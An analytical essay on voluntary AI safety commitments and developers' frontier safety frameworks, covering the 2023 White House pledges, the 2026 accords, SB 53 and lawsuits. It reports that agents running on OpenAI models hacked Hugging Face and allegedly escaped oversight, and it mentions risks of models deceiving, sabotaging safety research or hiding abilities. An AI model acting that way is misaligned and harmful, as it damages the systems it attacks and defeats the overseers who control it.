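President Biden's administration announced the first set of pledges in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments on generative AI. In September, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them and agreed to start work immediately, according to Tech Monitor's *Adobe and IBM among latest to sign AI watermarking code*. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues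 came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive check of whether these 16 companies had kept their commitments. It scores each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators derived from the commitments.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangerous abilities and flaws | 3 | 35% |
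| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect proprietary and unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Provenance | Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 7 | 64% |
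| Research on societal risks | Advance safety research and privacy, and protect children | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate workers and citizens | 3 | 35% |

(Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

The commitments covered fewer models than the table suggests. In July 2023 they applied only to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that never built anything stronger could have argued that it had promised nothing about the models it released. For the September group, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

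### Thirty yes-or-no indicators

The White House text did not specify what a company had to do to fulfil a commitment, so Wang and colleagues took 30 phrases from it verbatim and wrote criteria for each. On model weight security, the companies had promised to keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment", to give access only to people whose jobs required it, and to run an insider threat detection programme in line with the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. Each of these promises became an indicator worth one point.

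Anthropic earned two of the three points. It had described specific protections for its weights, such as requiring two people to act together, and its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme. It did not earn the point for limited access because the framework discussed tools for managing access without specifying that they applied to the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft also earned two points, for describing a secure research environment and access controls. Amazon and Google earned one each.

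Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship. They agreed in 363 cases, or 75.6%, compared with about half if they had answered at random. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers put much of the disagreement down to ambiguous wording in the commitments, so a company and its critics can easily disagree in good faith about whether it has complied.

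The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). No other company scored above 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

The points that every company earned were mostly easy to get. All 16 described what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. All 16 also got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. They had signed agreements that gave the Institute direct access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

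Model weight security had the lowest average score, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they list among the companies with zero but give full marks in the grid of individual scores. They also write that no company received full marks, so 17% is probably the figure they intended. The error, if it is one, changes the overall average by less than a percentage point.

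### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept the promise. The company may still have kept it, since the companies had not promised to publish evidence except under the commitment on public reporting. A company with an excellent programme for detecting theft by its own staff could have scored zero, and its security team may well have advised against describing the programme.

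Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that for each indicator on weight security at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. This argument is convincing for a general statement that an insider risk programme exists, but less so for the details an outsider would need to judge whether the programme catches anyone.

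Some companies scored zero for work they had at least partly done. Adobe tested its image generator, Firefly, with an internal red team, but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the team had covered. Amazon reported using several kinds of red-teaming, but got no point for reporting on adversarial testing because it had not published the results.

A point doesn't prove good conduct, because the researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

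The scoring was also inconsistent about promises that did not apply to a company. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically received all four provenance points. Anthropic's 24 points include these four, and without that commitment it would have 20 out of 26, or 77%. On weight security, companies that largely did not develop models got zeros for a promise that barely applied to them. The table's highest and lowest averages are therefore both somewhat exaggerated, although the eight companies that did make audio or image models still averaged about 84% on provenance.

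Companies assessed themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, without specifying that it covered AI systems. Anthropic had a web page listing what it had done about each of its commitments, and the researchers recommend that other developers copy this.

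American banks that use the standard privacy notice have to answer every row, but the AI companies did not have to answer anything. A form requiring a yes or no for each of the 30 indicators would have removed much of the uncertainty about the zeros, and companies could have completed it without revealing how their security worked.

### Early signatories and forum members

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better, averaging 69.0% compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September.

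These are almost the same comparison, because the July group consisted of the six forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average, so signing early seems to have made little difference apart from forum membership, though this rests on one company. Part of the forum members' lead also comes from the scoring. Membership was the main way to earn two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. All six members earned both points, and four of the other companies earned one each. These points account for about 5 of the 34 percentage points between members and the rest.

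Neither comparison can show that the pledge changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and did not score any developer that had never signed. Large developers that already employed safety researchers and published long reports on their models were likely to sign early, join the forum and score well, whether or not the pledge had any effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices simply fitted the commitments better. Sheng and Cranor's study of financial privacy notices had a control group and several years of data, so it could separate such explanations more easily.

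The other evidence of change comes from the companies. A year after the first commitments, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as some progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on information sharing and reporting. This broadly matches Wang's team's own scores, but it still doesn't show what the companies would have done without the pledge.

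Wang and colleagues end with three recommendations for governments. Commitments should be precise, with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that a company had met it. They should target particular companies or roles in the supply chain, so that companies that train models do not make the same promises as those that only use them. The public should also be able to verify them, for instance through a report six months later in which each company explains what it did and what it would have done anyway.

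### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The next big American pledge followed a run of security incidents involving AI and calls from some developers to slow down. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump, as reported by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord has four points:

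- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends
- staff with enough authority to make sure that models don't hack into other systems
- assessment by an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the company's progress on its controls

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it was "a start". On 3 December the White House announced deadlines after a meeting between officials and the companies, which CNA (2026) reported. (CNA's list of companies has SpaceX in place of xAI.)

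| Deadline | What the companies are to do | How the White House put it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | "will aim to" |
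| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | "committed to" |

Neither CNA nor LaCasse's article the next day, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported that any company had met a milestone early. LaCasse repeats a description of the deadlines as binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The phrase "will aim to" also fits poorly with a binding deadline.

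The accord is much more precise than the 2023 commitments. An outsider with access to the facts could easily establish whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, whereas Wang and colleagues had to invent criteria for whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. But the accord specifies which bodies a company must set up much more precisely than what those bodies should do. A developer's own safety framework, the kind of document at the centre of the commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024, mostly determines what the developer tests for and how it should respond to the results.

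The order of the deadlines makes this worse, because the auditor has to be in place a month before the minimum standards it would check against are due. The board committee could meet in January to review compliance with standards the company has not finished writing. Since the standards are "internal", each company apparently writes its own, much as Dutch banks set their own storage periods. Payment card assessors, by contrast, use test procedures that their clients did not write.

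The accord is fairly well targeted, since most of its signatories train frontier models. Nvidia, which also signed, mainly sells chips, and no report mentions different duties for it. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not this accord.

Verification is the weakest part. Only one milestone, announcing a process for controls, calls for a public statement. A company could hire its auditor, appoint its team and hold its committee meeting without any outsider hearing of it. The committee may be independent of management, but it is part of the company, and the reported terms do not require it to publish anything. The companies hire the auditors themselves, as merchants do under the payment card standard, and the terms do not specify who is qualified to be an auditor.

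### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, researchers and heads of AI laboratories by video, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. States and companies both signed the resulting declaration, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its premise is that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of advanced AI alone.

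Six countries signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Four non-profit organisations and ten companies also signed. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) takes the full list from the Canadian prime minister's office. The American treasury secretary took part in the talks, but BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration is still open to new signatories.

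The companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of serious incidents, and have ways to shut a model down. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that signatories also want to create a public repository of non-sensitive information about risk assessments, in a standard format that would allow comparisons between models. Evaluations are supposed to cover both malicious use and loss of control. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement includes no timetable or sanctions.

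The call has no dates, so it is less precise than the White House accord. It is also less well targeted, since companies that make image and video generators signed the same text as OpenAI. The repository could still help outsiders more than anything in the accord, if it makes developers as easy to compare as the standard notice made American banks. But if developers can skip questions, a gap in the repository will be as hard to interpret as a zero in Wang and colleagues' study. And if they alone decide what counts as sensitive, they may never publish the most important results.

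### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions, and on 4 December the King launched ten principles at Buckingham Palace. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended, according to The National.

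Reports differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to "signatories". But Antena 3's *Giganții AI s-au întâlnit cu Regele Charles și au convenit 10 reguli*, which also relays the BBC's reporting, says the companies agreed to the principles, as does LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*. The only explicit statement that no company formally signed is in Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), which deserves some caution because the site reposts other outlets' work. Ditchley's own account of the launch, carried in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), supports that statement, since it names no signatories and does not mention a signing. Most likely the companies helped to draft the text and endorsed it by attending.

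A signature would have made it clearer which company had accepted which sentence of the principles. It would not have made them enforceable, since Ditchley states that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Some of the sentences are quite strong. According to Freedom Bunker, decisions to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or liberty, must remain human decisions in substance as well as form. Red lines on biological weapons, AI that replicates itself and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. The National quotes a principle that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

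Most of these principles could not be used to score a company. They include no test for "proportionate" and no reporting requirement. They are addressed to anyone who develops or deploys AI, which is probably unavoidable in a statement of values but is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues advised.

| 2026 pledge | Precise? | Targeted? | Can the public verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Dates and bodies to set up, but little on what the controls must contain | Mostly frontier developers, all on the same terms | One public announcement, otherwise internal |
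| Paris call | Some specific promises, no dates | States, frontier developers and smaller AI companies under one text | Possibly, if the public repository appears |
| Dumfries House Principles | General values | Everyone who develops or deploys AI | No reporting |

### For and against pledges

The best argument for pledges is that companies can sign them quickly. The Dumfries discussions took under three months, and the White House had dates for its accord about two months after the signing. Congress was deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals for AI legislation obsolete. Companies can at least sign a pledge while the problem it addresses still exists, but they may not act on it quickly. More than 15 months after signing the 2023 commitments, ten of the 15 original signatories had published nothing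 that earned a point for protecting model weights.

Pledges also give companies, governments and critics a common vocabulary. Protection of model weights was one of the 2023 commitments, and it reappeared in the G7's code of conduct, guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and an executive order on AI infrastructure. The idea was probably already in circulation, so the pledge may have done more to spread it than to create it. The pledges were still useful to outsiders, because Wang and colleagues could not have scored the companies without a text the companies had accepted.

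It is less clear that pledges lead to law. Supporters can point to the 2023 commitments, which the companies presented as a stopgap until regulation arrived, and to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wants G20 leaders to ratify a global AI agreement in November 2027. But in the United States, a later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, no comparable federal statute has replaced it, and Duball describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap for legislation that Trump still opposes. A government that does not want to legislate can use a pledge as a reason to wait. It is impossible to tell from this record whether Congress would have acted sooner without the pledges, since the deadlock has other causes.

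Critics mostly object to the lack of consequences. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris call, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA also complained that the call had no means of enforcement. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued after the White House meeting that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, welcomed the Dumfries principles but said that the companies could not go on acting as if they decide what happens.

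These critics are right about the wording of the pledges, but existing law may give a pledge some force. The FTC might act, as it did in the Snapchat case, if a developer told customers that an external auditor monitored its models when none did. It would be much harder to show that a developer had deceived anyone by failing to empower a team. The FTC would also have to be willing to act. When Trump listed the bodies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

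Even without agency action, courts might treat the accord as evidence of industry custom. A developer that has no external auditor when its model causes harm will be in a much weaker legal position if all six companies have auditors in early 2027 than if the deadlines pass and only one or two have hired one.

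## AI developers' own safety frameworks

Six companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors, who will need written rules to check against. For now, most of what a frontier developer has put in writing about dangerous models is in its safety framework, which it writes itself and can revise at any time. Before 2026, no American law required a company to follow its framework.

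### From three frameworks to twelve

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Later in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to test their models for severe risks, to define the point at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. Each was to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

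Outsiders could easily check whether signatories had kept their promise to publish frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only three signatories had detailed frameworks in August 2024. METR counted twelve in both its March and December 2025 editions. The increase came around the deadline.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI on its devices. The other 12 of the 20 signatories had kept their promise to publish a frontier safety framework, including all six companies in the 2026 White House accord. Publishing a framework is therefore a sectoral norm among the large American developers, but a weaker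 one elsewhere.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post about the latest rewrite of its policy, Anthropic says it had hoped for a "race to the top" in which other companies would copy the policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon did. Anthropic's policy plausibly influenced those two, but the Seoul deadline probably mattered more for most of the other companies.

### What the frameworks have in common

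Most frameworks consist of if-then promises. The developer picks a way a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold at which a model would make this much more likely. It then tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards, usually to protect the model weights from theft and block dangerous uses. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must hold back the release or stop development.

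In December 2025 METR recorded which of nine elements appeared in each of the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
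| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability, inside or outside the company | 12 | None |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 | None |

METR checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI cover all nine. All twelve frameworks share three elements, including a procedure for changing the framework. METR recorded whether each element was present, not how strict it was or whether the company complied. It counted mere intentions to set up oversight as accountability, and it credited xAI with thresholds although xAI's framework describes them as ones that it "may utilize".

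The frameworks also cover different risks. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI adds AI that improves itself, and Google DeepMind adds manipulation and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Cohere's framework is mostly about ordinary harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. A developer can therefore follow its own framework fully without assessing a danger that a competitor considers severe.

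Thresholds are hard to compare even when two frameworks cover the same risk. Anthropic's long-standing threshold for weapons was a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to obtain and use them. OpenAI's is "meaningful" help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with what would happen without generative AI. Two companies could therefore test the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold for that risk.

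Anthropic has found that even a single company can struggle to tell whether its models have crossed a risk threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic says it added the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. An external auditor would struggle to say whether the threshold had required them.

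### Two releases compared with the promises

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. System cards became a sectoral norm before any American law required something like them. They are the most convenient place to compare a developer's framework with its conduct, although the developer decides which conduct to describe.

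| | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 | An assessment in four risk categories, with a tier from one to three in each |
| Where the company made it | At the launch of Opus 4.5 | In its Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
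| What it published | The report, on 10 February 2026 | Results under a different framework, with no tiers as of 14 September 2026 |

Anthropic's framework at the time required a written case about misalignment risks, and how the company had reduced them, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published the sabotage report it had promised when it released the previous model, rather than rely on that judgement alone.

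In this case Anthropic did more than its framework strictly required. Anyone can verify that the report exists and when it appeared, but it is harder to check that the model was below the threshold, because Anthropic made that decision itself. The company calls the report the "external-facing version", so its staff may have read more than the public did.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53, a California law in force since the start of 2026. The framework covers four categories of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and sets separate safeguards for each risk tier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported an accusation by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, that OpenAI had published no tiers for a preview of GPT-5.6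 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or Astra. The group counted at least three violations of the law.

The system cards did contain results under the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so the public got no assessment of that danger under either document.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. This answer falls short because the newer document does more than describe the older one. In it, OpenAI also promises tiers, which readers cannot find. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, but that would probably not be enough, because SB 53 also requires large developers releasing a new model to publish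 a summary of the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks.

Unlike the American banks' privacy notice, system cards have no fixed rows, and a watchdog had to compare two documents to notice the gap.

Companies also sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed four. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed one test without updating the policy, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and not designed the tests in one area to show the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, and the lapses do look minor. In three of the four cases Anthropic responded by changing or clarifying the policy, for instance by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It may well have had good reasons, since rushed tests are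 worse tests. Still, a company that can change its own rules can comply with them without changing its conduct.

The same thing may have happened in May 2025, when Anthropic first activated stricter safeguards known as ASL-3. That month it also amended a footnote so that the standard's security half no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Someone who read only the announcement of the new safeguards, without the old footnote, would not know that the company had narrowed the standard.

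### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

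Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two sometimes differ widely. For models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about the second-highest of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, identify the most worrying ways of making such weapons, and share recommendations with policymakers.

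A promise to delay survives only in an appendix on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
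| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for about the same effort or less | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic also said that its policy's thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that Washington had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the security it would need at higher levels might be impossible for a single company, since RAND describes the highest level as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards so that it could easily comply, but that this would have made them pointless.

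Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change in a personal capacity. He expected some people to be upset, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the pledge to pause was never as firm as people thought, and the new text describes it more honestly.

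I think the honesty argument is fairly strong, but it also means that outsiders had been relying on a promise with an exit.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the competitor clauses apply, and companies rarely know what their rivals have not yet released. The second promise also depends on all competitors, so one careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from it, and the policy does not require any delay in a close race with that developer.

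OpenAI had already added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirms that the risks have changed and publicly announces the adjustment. Each clause is reasonable for the company that wrote it, but if every framework allows a developer to do less when a competitor does, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

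The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead a race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races. He also calls Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". Anthropic would answer that a company that fell behind could not set an example, but there is no good evidence on how much influence it would lose by falling behind.

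In November 2026, Anthropic suspended the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the six-week training delay as proactive and not a response to a particular danger. Version 3.1 of the company's policy had already clarified that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, although Amodei called the delays costly. The company showed more caution than the weaker wording of its February policy suggested, but because the pause is voluntary, it can end the pause whenever it wants.

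Pressure can also make a framework stricter. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold. It also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, which suggests that the company changed its practices as well as the framework's wording.

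### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added more disclosure. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones, and must explain where its practice has departed from the previous report. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated targets, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

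One of Anthropic's nonbinding goals was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of bug bounties that ran from April to September. This is a more specific account of what a developer did than most binding commitments have produced. However, Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and graded the result, so the case for nonbinding goals would be stronger if someone else had done the grading.

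Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers, and its rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than those for payment card assessors. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income. But a review is required only when a report both covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable, and in February it said none of its current models required a review. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review.

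Anthropic also promises that a third party will check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer will not judge whether the safeguards worked, so the company could pass in the way Waldman describes, by having its paperwork in order.

By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, its ninth version in under three years and its fifth since February. A court or auditor would first have to establish which version applied on the day in question.

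### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) turned frameworks into legal obligations. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer must describe, among other matters, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law does not set the thresholds or how strict they should be. A developer that breaks its own rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

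The mechanism resembles the FTC's case against Snapchat, except that the FTC has to show that a company deceived its customers, while California, under SB 53, only has to show that the company did not follow its own framework. A developer may still change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it has no enforcement record yet. Its main effect may be to give officials in a second state a reason to read the frameworks.

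Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for these laws. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and says it will address legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents. For an outsider who wants to know what a company must do under SB 53, the compliance document is a better starting point than the policy, though it usually gets much less attention.

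### Accusations and a lawsuit

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). It was the first public accusation under the law to draw much notice. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said this rating should have triggered protections against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

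OpenAI said that this reading was wrong, but accepted that its wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in the model's safety report that the extra protections applied only when a high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. That objection seems right, because a company that interprets its framework in the same document that announces the model can choose a reading that permits the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not announce a case.

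California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after agents running on its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first state lawsuit over such attacks.

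The caption of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

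Bonta may have relied on older laws partly because a deception case needs a public assurance and facts that contradict it, while a case under SB 53 also needs agreement on what the framework required, which OpenAI had already disputed once. If so, a company's plain public statements may expose it to more legal risk than the technical clauses of its framework.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

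A law that enforces a company's own safety rules gives the company a reason to write weaker ones. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a modest plan and following it.

Anthropic dropped its pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which fits the worry that legal liability leads developers to weaken their commitments. But the company gave detailed reasons unrelated to liability, and it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps a separate document for legal compliance. Some frameworks were also vague before SB 53 took effect. In December 2025, METR found that some set no conditions for halting development and that xAI's used the phrase "may utilize".

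The safety framework OpenAI wrote for regulators covers loss of control and manipulation, which its voluntary framework does not track. This is probably because the EU's code of practice requires developers to define risk tiers, so OpenAI could not choose its own minimum. The difference suggests that a law can lead developers to promise more if it specifies what a framework must contain, but California's SB 53 mostly leaves the content to the developer.

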